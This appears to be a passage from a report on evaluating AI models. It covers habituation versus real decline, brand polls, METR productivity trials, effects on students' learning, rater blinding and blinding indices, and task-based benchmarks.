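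In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the team behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex had investigated and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team blamed several smaller faults and gradual changes in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features. All three investigations were internal, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts of what they found and ruled out.

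### Telling habituation from decline

Habituation means that people judge a model more strictly as they grow used to it, even though its answers are as good as before. Arena's blind voters became harder to please between 2023 and 2024, even when comparing fixed versions of models, so rising standards are a plausible explanation for some complaints.

To tell whether ratings fell because raters became stricter or because answers got worse, someone has to save answers while the model is new. Suppose people rate a set of answers 8 out of 10 in January. In June, the researcher runs the same prompts again, mixes the old and new answers, removes the dates and asks people to rate them all. The January answers now get 7 and the June answers 6.5. Of the 1.5-point drop, one point comes from stricter raters, because the January text hasn't changed, and half a point comes from worse answers. On tasks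 with checkable results, the researcher can score both sets of answers directly instead of using raters.

The new answers have to come from the product that people are complaining about. In the 2026 case, Anthropic's API, which developers use to connect directly, was unaffected, so a test run through it would not have shown what was wrong with Claude Code. Detecting intermittent faults also requires many repetitions, from several accounts and at different times of day.

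Users' reports can help narrow down the cause of a perceived decline. Rising standards can't explain Thai characters in an English answer, and a sudden increase in complaints on one date points to a change made around then. Anthropic saw such an increase on 29 August 2025 but didn't immediately connect it with the traffic change it had made that day.

Sometimes the test is no longer possible. Surge used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI updated from time to time and withdrew on 17 February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that the latest fixed version still available dates from November 2024. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI can now run the GPT-4o that people were campaigning to keep.

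### Polls of named brands

After a launch, journalists and companies often use polls to find out which AI people like best. Three such polls in 2026 each had a different winner.

| Poll | Who answered | Measure | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority, June | Over 2,000 votes from its readers | Preferred service | 71.5% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| YouGov preference, March–July | UK users of AI | Favourite among tools they would consider | 11.3% | 30.0% | 4.3% |
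| YouGov satisfaction, March–July | UK current and former users of each tool | Satisfied minus dissatisfied | 46.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 |

Android Authority covers phones that run Google's software. In *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever*, Walker (2026) attributes Gemini's win to readers who use AI mainly on their phones. One reader praised how well Gemini worked with a Samsung phone, a watch and a car, and mentioned the storage that came with the subscription. These are good reasons to choose Gemini, but they would still hold if the model were somewhat weaker.

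YouGov's preference and satisfaction rankings come from the same tracking survey over the same months, so they differ because of the questions and who could answer them. YouGov (2026) found that 92.7% of UK AI users had heard of ChatGPT, but only 36.6% had heard of Claude. People can't prefer a tool they don't know, which lowers Claude's 4.3% share in the preference ranking. The satisfaction ranking counts only people who have used the tool. Many of Claude's users presumably sought it out, while ChatGPT attracts people who try it because it is famous. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* makes a similar point about preinstalled assistants such as Siri.

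The satisfaction ranking also depends on how it treats former users. Sellers (2026), in *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*, scores current and former users separately. Among current users, DeepSeek came first with 77.2, ahead of Claude with 74.5 and ChatGPT with 66.6. Among former users, Claude scored 21.8 and ChatGPT 2.9. If the overall score is a weighted average of the two groups, former users made up about a third of the total for both Claude and ChatGPT but accounted for more than half of Claude's lead over ChatGPT. In an American Customer Satisfaction Index survey of six platforms, neither Claude nor ChatGPT came first, according to SlashGear's *Not ChatGPT, Not Claude* (2026).

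Survey ratings of accuracy can partly reflect how well known a tool is. YouGov asked people which tools give accurate or inaccurate information and scored each tool by the difference between the two shares. ChatGPT scored 7.3 and Claude 1.9, but people who had never heard of a tool counted as zero. Among those who had heard of each tool, Claude scored 5.2 and ChatGPT would score about 7.9 by the same calculation, which cuts the gap by about half. The adjusted scores still measure people's impressions of accuracy.

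In YouGov's surveys, preference for Gemini rose from 7.0% in March to 11.4% in July, during a large advertising campaign. YouGov doesn't claim that the advertising caused the rise. The March sample may have been little more than 100 people, in which case chance could explain a change of that size.

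## How people judge their own performance with AI

Satisfaction polls show whether people like a tool. An employer deciding whether to pay for one also wants to know whether it speeds up the work, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask the staff. But "it saved me an hour" is a harder judgement than a vote between two answers. A voter has both answers on the screen, while a worker has done the task once, with AI, and has to imagine the alternative:

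time saved = imagined time without AI − time with AI

A modest error in guessing how long a task would have taken without AI can cause a large error in the estimated time saved. Suppose a task took three hours with AI and would have taken three and a half without it. A worker who guesses four and a half hours has overestimated the time without AI by 29%, but reports saving an hour and a half, three times the true figure. Repeating the task without AI wouldn't show the true saving, because the worker would already know the solution.

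### METR's trial of early 2025

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of many similar tasks people do with AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to either allow or forbid AI.

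They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
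| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The interval almost reaches zero, so the true slowdown may have been very small. It is more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even a 2% slowdown would contradict their belief that AI had made the tasks 20% faster.

The measured result also relies on self-reports, because the developers recorded how long they had spent on each task. They forecast task times reasonably well, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. On average, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 without it. Someone who believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the same task would have taken 149 minutes without it.

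After working with AI, the developers gave an estimate only 4 percentage points closer to the measured result than their forecast, which had been off by 43. This is consistent with expectations strongly influencing judgements, but the developers' expectations were not randomly assigned, so something else could have caused the error. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and people may mistake easier work for faster work. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers did so only because they misjudged their speed.

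Optimism may also have contributed to the slowdown. Because AI was optional, developers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism among five likely causes. The others are the developers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects (over a million lines on average), the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. Several of these would matter less to someone starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code.

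### Developers who refuse to work without AI

The slowdown does not apply to current tools. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on that trial, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Measured change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
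|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

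The main problem was that developers had come to expect so much from AI that many would not work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40, so the true saving is 30%. If the developer holds back 30 of those 40 tasks, the trial covers the remaining 70 and measures a saving of about 17%. Random assignment and accurate timing can't correct this error, because the missing tasks never enter the trial.

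High expectations therefore probably raised the developers' own estimates in the first trial and lowered the measured speedup in the second. How much they lowered it depends on whether developers were right about the tasks they held back. The first trial gives some reason to doubt their judgement, but a difference between two hours and twenty hours is much harder to misjudge than a difference of 20%.

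Other problems make the result harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. If people abandon the longest of those tasks, the average time without AI falls and the measured speedup shrinks. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken.

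METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a later pilot in which no one had to give up AI. Everyone worked on the same problem, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

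### Speed and value

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover many more kinds of work. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, how much AI had helped them. METR asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful the person's work had become).

The speedup people report and the value AI adds to their work can differ widely even if everyone answers accurately. Suppose an analyst spends 35 hours of a 40-hour week doing the usual work at the usual speed, and uses AI in the other five to build dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 75 hours, so the analyst can truthfully report a speedup of almost 1.9 times. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as six hours of the usual work, the week's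 output was 2.5% more valuable than that of a usual week.

Epoch AI makes the same point about its estimate of how long AI-assisted software work would have taken by hand. Without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so the estimated time saved is an upper bound.

Respondents to METR's survey reported a median speedup of 3 times. Their median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of these questions, they estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

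METR warns that the results are "not necessarily grounded in reality", and cites the gap of about 40 percentage points in its first trial. It looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

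METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have corrected for the overestimates in the first trial, or overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, hearing about a study lowered the gains people reported, which is the opposite of the effect of hype.

Self-reports still serve as evidence in important decisions. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the survey provided little support for it. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and objected to how the questions were framed.

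In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study led by Google, more than 600 scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They also described a substantial need to check AI's output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so saving time on generating hypotheses may not mean that more of them get tested.

### Costs that fall on colleagues

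Even an accurate report of one's own speed can overstate how much a team has gained. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of programming, task tracking and meetings. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more code needed revision. A programmer who says "I write code faster now" may be right, but the extra time a colleague spends checking that code offsets part of the time saved.

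Other workplace records show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster.

Researchers can also try to infer productivity from output instead of asking people to judge it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies that a typical researcher's effective output at least doubled. The argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Counting lines avoids the biases of memory but still requires a judgment about the value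 of the extra code.

METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, using data on model performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, although the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

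### Schoolwork and reasoning tests

Students can see how well they do with AI, but they need to know how well they would do without it, because they cannot use it in the exam.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in autumn 2023. In four 90-minute maths sessions, some students practised with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had safeguards meant to protect learning. All the students then took a test without AI.

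During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the later test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but its users did no better on the test than students without AI.

Many students with GPT Base had asked for solutions and copied them, but they did not notice that they had learned less. If they had given the tutor a high rating after practice, it would have been a reasonable judgement of how many problems the tutor helped them solve, but not of how much they had learned.

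*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites earlier research in which learners overestimated their understanding when they practised with support that was missing from the test. AI may make this problem worse because its answers are so easy to read. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) explains that people normally check their understanding when they notice difficulty, and that instant, fluent answers remove this signal. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students may therefore give the highest ratings to the features that teach them least. This argument is plausible, but it draws on general research about learning and doesn't show how often students' ratings of AI tutors conflict with how much they learn.

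People can also misjudge how well they have done, even when AI has helped. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people produced similar results.

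People often overrate themselves without AI, so it may not have caused the whole overestimate. In Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study, the weakest quarter of students thought they had done better than 62% of their peers. The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, but Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI. Overestimating a score is also different from overestimating how much AI helped. Someone who thinks they scored 17 when they scored 13 could still be right about how much AI added, if they also overestimated their score without it by four points. But the two errors are not always equal. In Kosch and colleagues' second word-puzzle experiment, people expected the sham AI to help only because they underestimated how well they would do without it.

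### Preference and performance in usability research

Usability researchers were comparing users' opinions with their performance long before chatbots. *Measuring Usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) collected 113 such comparisons from 57 studies. In about 75% of them, users preferred the design with which they performed better.

*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) reanalysed the raw data of 73 studies and found much weaker relationships.

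| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Errors and similar measures with speed | 0.25 |
| Speed with satisfaction | 0.20 |
| Errors and similar measures with satisfaction | 0.16 |

If speed and satisfaction both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the more satisfied of two users is also the faster one only about 56% of the time. Nielsen and Levy's figure of 75% is probably higher partly because they compared average performance and average opinion for whole groups, which cancels out much of the variation between individuals. Hornbæk and Law used the individual measurements.

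That gives some reason to trust the average opinion of many users more than one person's, but averaging can't remove an error that most people share. The METR developers' average estimate of AI's effect was 39 percentage points too favourable. Hornbæk and Law also found that people's perceptions of something, such as how long a task took, generally did not correlate with objective measurements of it. Users' answers to a more specific question, such as how much time they saved, are therefore not necessarily more accurate than their ratings of satisfaction.

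## Hiding which model is which

If most raters admire the same company, averaging their ratings won't remove the effect of that admiration, but hiding the company's name might. Medical researchers call this blinding. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, traces it to Benjamin Franklin, who blindfolded people so they couldn't tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique. The experiment showed that mesmerism was a sham.

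According to the guide, blinding matters most when the outcome involves judgement, such as pain, and less when it is objective, such as death. Ratings of AI answers are entirely judgements, yet many researchers don't say whether they blinded their raters. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review, covers 142 studies in which people assessed language models for medical use. Blinding was reported in 41 studies and not used in 20, while 80 gave no information about it.

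### How to hide a model's identity

Raters can learn which model they are judging from more than its name, so a blind comparison takes several steps.

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hide the models' names | Judging an answer by its maker's reputation |
| Put the answers in a new random order each time | Learning that one position always belongs to the same model |
| Filter out answers that name their maker | Reading the name in the text |
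| Give the answers the same formatting | Recognising a model by its layout |
| Show the answers at the same speed | Recognising a slow model by the wait |
| Reveal the names only after the vote | Voting for a reputation |

The effect of hiding model names depends on when it starts. Arena hides the names before a visitor types anything, so a belief about a particular model can't change how the visitor writes the prompt, how hard they work or how they judge the answer. When researchers record conversations with named models and hide the names only from later raters, such beliefs can't change how the raters judge the answers, but they can still change the users' prompts and effort.

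Using the same code for all of a model's answers can also reveal which model wrote them. The CONSORT guide warns that if one code always stands for the same treatment, identifying one patient's treatment can reveal everyone else's. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, labelled six AI systems A to F, so a rater who recognised one answer from system C could have identified all its other answers. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, avoided this by giving each of 312 answers its own code.

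Making the answers look alike can require limiting what a system does. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) had cardiologists review heart-scan measurements made by either an AI or a sonographer, an ultrasound specialist. The AI could have marked every heartbeat in a recording, but it marked only one, as a busy sonographer would.

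Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, restricted chatbots to plain text and acknowledged that this might affect how they express their answers. The developer of the blind GPT-5 test made a similar choice. The results describe the models under those restrictions. If layout helps readers, the restrictions remove part of what makes an answer good.

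Some signs of which model produced an output are hard to remove. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which uses language models as raters, automatically strips such signs from each output. It reports no simple way to do this for AI-generated video and music, which can contain watermarks.

### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding removes the influence of beliefs about a particular model, but raters still have their own tastes and can't check many of the answers. In Ozcan and Allaf's study, three orthodontists rated replies to patients' messages without knowing whether Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash had written them. For the 60 English messages, Gemini scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for GPT-4o and 3.85 for Claude. Its replies averaged 547 words, about twice as long as the others.

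Reply length correlated with total score at 0.75, and Gemini was slightly behind after scores were adjusted for length. Hiding the model names can't show whether the extra length made the replies better.

Hiding the models' names also doesn't remove voters' general beliefs about AI. A voter who thinks that a good AI answer has headings and a confident tone will favour such answers whoever made the model. A low opinion of AI in general mostly cancels out when a voter chooses between two AI answers, but not when people compare AI with human work and can tell which is which.

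*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with and without blinding. Five doctors first asked three named AI systems real clinical questions and rated the answers. Later, without knowing the source of each answer, they rated answers from the same systems mixed with answers written by a person. The median rating of the AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 both times.

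This is weak evidence that the names made no difference. The doctors asked different questions in the two stages. They wrote their own prompts in the first, but in the second, researchers wrote the prompts and made the answers similar in length, layout and style. These changes could have hidden an effect of the names. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that, if ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more.

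### Recognising a model by its style

The text of an answer can reveal which model wrote it, even when the model's name is hidden. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested whether software trained on examples could tell if an anonymous answer came from one particular model. For most of the models tested, the software was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking the author from dozens of models would be harder, and ordinary voters have no such software, so the result does not show how often voters recognise a model.

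The researchers were mainly concerned that someone could use this information to vote dishonestly for a favourite model, a threat that *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also addresses. Arena already filtered out votes on answers that mentioned a model's name, blocked bots, limited the rate of requests and looked for malicious users. After the researchers reported the problem in August 2024, Arena worked with them on further defences, including logins and a test to tell people from bots. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

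These defences make cheating harder, but an honest visitor can still recognise a familiar style. Arena names both models after every vote, so regular visitors get practice at matching styles to models.

People can recognise some AI work easily. In an experiment in *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), participants looked at one presentation slide at a time and said whether a person or an AI had made it. They attributed 23.6% of the slides made by people to AI, which serves as a baseline. The figure was 77.4% for slides made by Claude Code, but 10.7% for slides made by the researchers' own system. How easily people recognise AI work can therefore depend heavily on which system made it, so blinding may work for one model and fail for another in the same comparison.

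### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can test blinding by asking raters which model they think they judged. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, recommend such a check for medical chatbot studies because style can reveal the source. Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004, turns the guesses into one number:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters

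If 60 of 100 raters guess right, 20 guess wrong and 20 say they don't know, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. It is 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equally common. Researchers often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as a sign of good blinding, but *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) calls these limits ad hoc.

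The index also helps estimate how much influence a name still has. Suppose that knowing the names would shift a voter's log-odds by 0.2 towards the more famous model, as in the earlier invented example. Voters who guess right shift towards that model's answer, those who guess wrong shift equally far towards the other, and the rest don't shift. With an index of 0.40, the average shift is about 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 14 Elo points. This assumes that voters had already made their guesses when they voted.

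Some AI evaluations report this check, mostly in medicine. Examples include He and colleagues, Vollmer and colleagues, and *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025), which asked senior radiologists whether material came from an AI or a junior colleague. The last column applies Bang's formula to each study's pooled guesses.

| Evaluation | What raters had to guess | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Index |
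|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | AI or sonographer | 32.3% | 24.2% | 43.4% | 0.08 |
| *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* | AI or junior radiologist | 26.8% | 24.9% | 48.3% | 0.02 |
| Vollmer and colleagues | AI with or without access to a medical guideline | 98.5% | 1.5% | – | 0.97 |

The first two evaluations hid the source of measurements and diagnostic material, which reveal less about their origin than several paragraphs of prose do. Vollmer and colleagues tested written answers about mouth cancer and deleted every citation, because the system with access to the guideline cited its sources far more often than the others. The three experts could still tell the systems apart almost every time.

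Ozcan and Allaf came closest to testing whether raters can tell which model is which. They showed three orthodontists 30 answers each and asked whether Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini had written them. The orthodontists were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. With three models, someone guessing at random is wrong twice as often as right, so Bang's formula would give random guessing a score of −0.33 instead of 0. Counting each wrong guess as half corrects this. The orthodontists then score 0.13, 0.07 and 0.20, the same as the chance-adjusted scores that Ozcan and Allaf report.

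The researchers conclude that the blinding held. It may have, but all three raters guessed correctly more often than the one in three expected by chance. With at most 90 guesses in total, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true rate could be close to chance or as high as one in two. Part of the excess could also be luck, because the mix of answers was uneven. The researchers had excluded 48 incomplete Gemini replies, so a rater who always said "Claude" would have been right about 38% of the time. Orthodontists may also be worse at recognizing models than people who use several chatbots every day.

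*AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (2025) reports that no evaluator said they had recognised a model. This is a weaker check than asking evaluators to guess, because people who aren't asked may not mention a suspicion. Tests of blinding are rare even in medicine. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* (2023) cites a review in which only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials (2%) reported one.

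### What the guesses can and can't show

An index for a single group can be misleading. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe a trial in which all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham treatment also thought it was real, so the guesses depended very little on the treatment. If raters attributed every answer to ChatGPT, the index for ChatGPT's answers would also be 1, even though nobody had recognised them. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) proposes comparing how often the two groups make the same guess. In the acupuncture trial, the difference is only 10 percentage points.

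"Don't know" answers are also hard to interpret, because some people who give them have a suspicion. In a surgical trial with 26 patients, described in *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test* (2011), the index was 0.15 in one group and 0.31 in the other. When the researchers replaced "don't know" answers with forced guesses, the values became 0.38 and 0.08. Each group had only 13 patients, so one patient switching from a wrong guess to a right one would move the index by 0.15.

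The hardest problem is that people can guess correctly which model wrote which answer because one answer is better. Suppose voters on a site like Arena see the two models' names after voting and have to match them to the answers. None recognises either model's style, so they all match the more famous name with the answer they preferred. If the famous model won 70% of the votes, 70% of the guesses are right and 30% are wrong, so the index is 0.40, even though the names had no influence on the votes.

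The CONSORT guide doesn't require tests of blinding because a patient who gets better may correctly guess from the improvement that they received the real drug. Similarly, voters on a voting site may identify a model correctly because they recognise its style, or only because they assume the more famous model wrote the answer they preferred. The voting results could help separate these explanations, since voters who rely on that assumption will guess wrong whenever they prefer the less famous model's answer, while voters who recognise the style will guess right whichever answer they prefer.

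Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the experts in their study could tell which answers were based on the guideline, partly from surface clues left in the text and partly because those answers were more complete. The experts rated these answers 0.61 points higher for accuracy on a five-point scale. An LLM judge that wasn't told which answers had used the guideline rated them 0.64 points higher, so there is no sign that the experts' knowledge inflated the difference. But the same clues may have affected the judge's ratings. Vollmer and colleagues therefore based their conclusions mainly on measures that didn't depend on the experts, such as whether the cited passages matched those the system had retrieved.

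### When the name has to show

In some evaluations, researchers can't hide the model's identity. An employee who has used ChatGPT for six months knows its name, and the employer may want to know how well it works under that name. Researchers then have to measure the influence of expectations or balance it out.

In a crossed design, researchers vary what people are told about a model independently of which model they use. The invented ratings below, out of 10, show how this separates the effect of what people are told from the effect of the model itself.

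| Model actually used | Told it is the famous model | Told it is the unknown model |
|---|---|---|
| Famous model | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Unknown model | 7.2 | 6.6 |

An ordinary survey would find a one-point gap, 7.6 against 6.6. The model accounts for 0.4 points of that gap (the difference down either column), and the name accounts for the other 0.6 (the difference across either row).

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used a larger version of this design, but had only nine people for each combination of model and description, too few to say much about any one of them. Haverals and Martin also varied the two independently by swapping the labels on literary passages.

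The design requires deceiving people, so researchers need ethical approval and have to explain the deception afterwards. As with blinding, someone who knows Claude's style may notice when "ChatGPT" writes like Claude. An employer can't easily keep up a false name for six months, so crossed experiments mostly measure first impressions. They also test only the descriptions researchers provide. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* did not measure what participants already thought of the models named on the page.

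In a sham-AI control, one group gets a real AI system and another gets a sham described in the same way. If both groups expect the same benefit, the difference between their results is the effect of the real system.

The method fails if people see through the sham. In Kloft and colleagues' letter task, only 27 of 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, while 27 had partly believed and 10 had not believed at all. The researchers asked only after revealing the trick, so some people may have overstated their doubts. For example, a real system might raise scores by 20 points, and believing in it might add another 10. If everyone believes in the real system but only half believe in the sham, the measured difference is 25 points, five of which come from belief.

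That sham supposedly adjusted the pace of a task, which people couldn't easily check. A sham chatbot would have to write something, and most people would soon notice if it was useless. Researchers could use an older, weaker chatbot instead, but the experiment would then measure how much better the new one is than the old one, not how much it helps compared with no AI.

**An expectation questionnaire.** The cheapest option is to ask people what they expect before they start. Kloft and colleagues needed only four questions, about overall performance, speed, and the number of correct answers with and without the AI. A researcher can then include expectation as a covariate, an extra variable in the statistical model, and estimate how ratings would differ between models if people expected the same from both:

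adjusted gap = gap in ratings − slope × gap in expectations

The slope is how much higher people rate a model, on average, for each extra point they expected from it.

Adjusting for expectations can remove real differences between models, because people often have good reason to expect more from the better one. Suppose that people with no prior beliefs would rate model A at 7 and model B at 6. Actual users expect 8 from A and 6 from B, and their ratings shift 30% of the way towards what they expected. They rate A at 7.3 and B at 6.0, so their expectations widen the gap from 1.0 to 1.3.

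If the slope is 0.3, the adjusted gap is 1.3 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.7, which is too small because subtracting the whole effect of expectations also removes the part that came from A's real quality. The slope could easily be steeper, because someone whose work suits a model will both expect more from it and get better results. With a slope of 0.5, the adjusted gap is only 0.3, so the adjustment removes most of A's real lead.

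A short questionnaire can also cause the opposite error, leaving some of the hype in the ratings, because careless answers usually make the measured slope too shallow. A straight-line adjustment fits badly if modest hype raises ratings and extreme hype lowers them. Randomly assigning the descriptions, as in a crossed design, avoids confusing hype with deserved reputation, because good and bad models are then equally likely to get a flattering description.

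## Scoring the work instead of asking for opinions

Preference ratings would still be opinions even if hype didn't affect them. Task-based evaluation instead scores the result of a task, such as whether a program works or how long a job took. People still have to decide what counts as a good result, and they do so at different points in the four main methods.

| Method | What it measures | Where human judgement enters |
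|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Whether the result passes fixed tests | Choosing the tasks and writing the tests |
| Rubric (a list of points to check) | How many required points the work satisfies | Choosing the points, and deciding whether the work satisfies them |
| Blind comparison by professionals | How often professionals think the work is at least as good as a colleague's | Every comparison |
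| Randomised trial of people working with AI | How much AI changes people's results | Choosing the tasks and judging the quality of the results |

Terminal-Bench-Science is a typical automatic check. An AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) attempts 70 scientific research tasks, and it solves a task only if its work passes every test. But a test catches only the errors its author thought of. In Wen and colleagues' study, some wrong programs passed every test the student raters wrote.

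FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects. It uses tests and a rubric to estimate whether the project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October 2026, at 46%.

The scoring rule can greatly affect a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that GDP.pdf, a test on long documents, gives credit only for answers that satisfy every point in the rubric. If a model satisfied each point in a ten-point rubric 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get credit for only about 35% of its answers (0.9^10). The best score on GDP.pdf in October was 33%, which is compatible with answers that are mostly right.

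Randomised trials that measure only time can miss differences in quality. METR's trials of developers mainly measured time, and some developers in the second trial told METR that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. For example, they might write more tests or documentation in one case than in the other.

### GDPval

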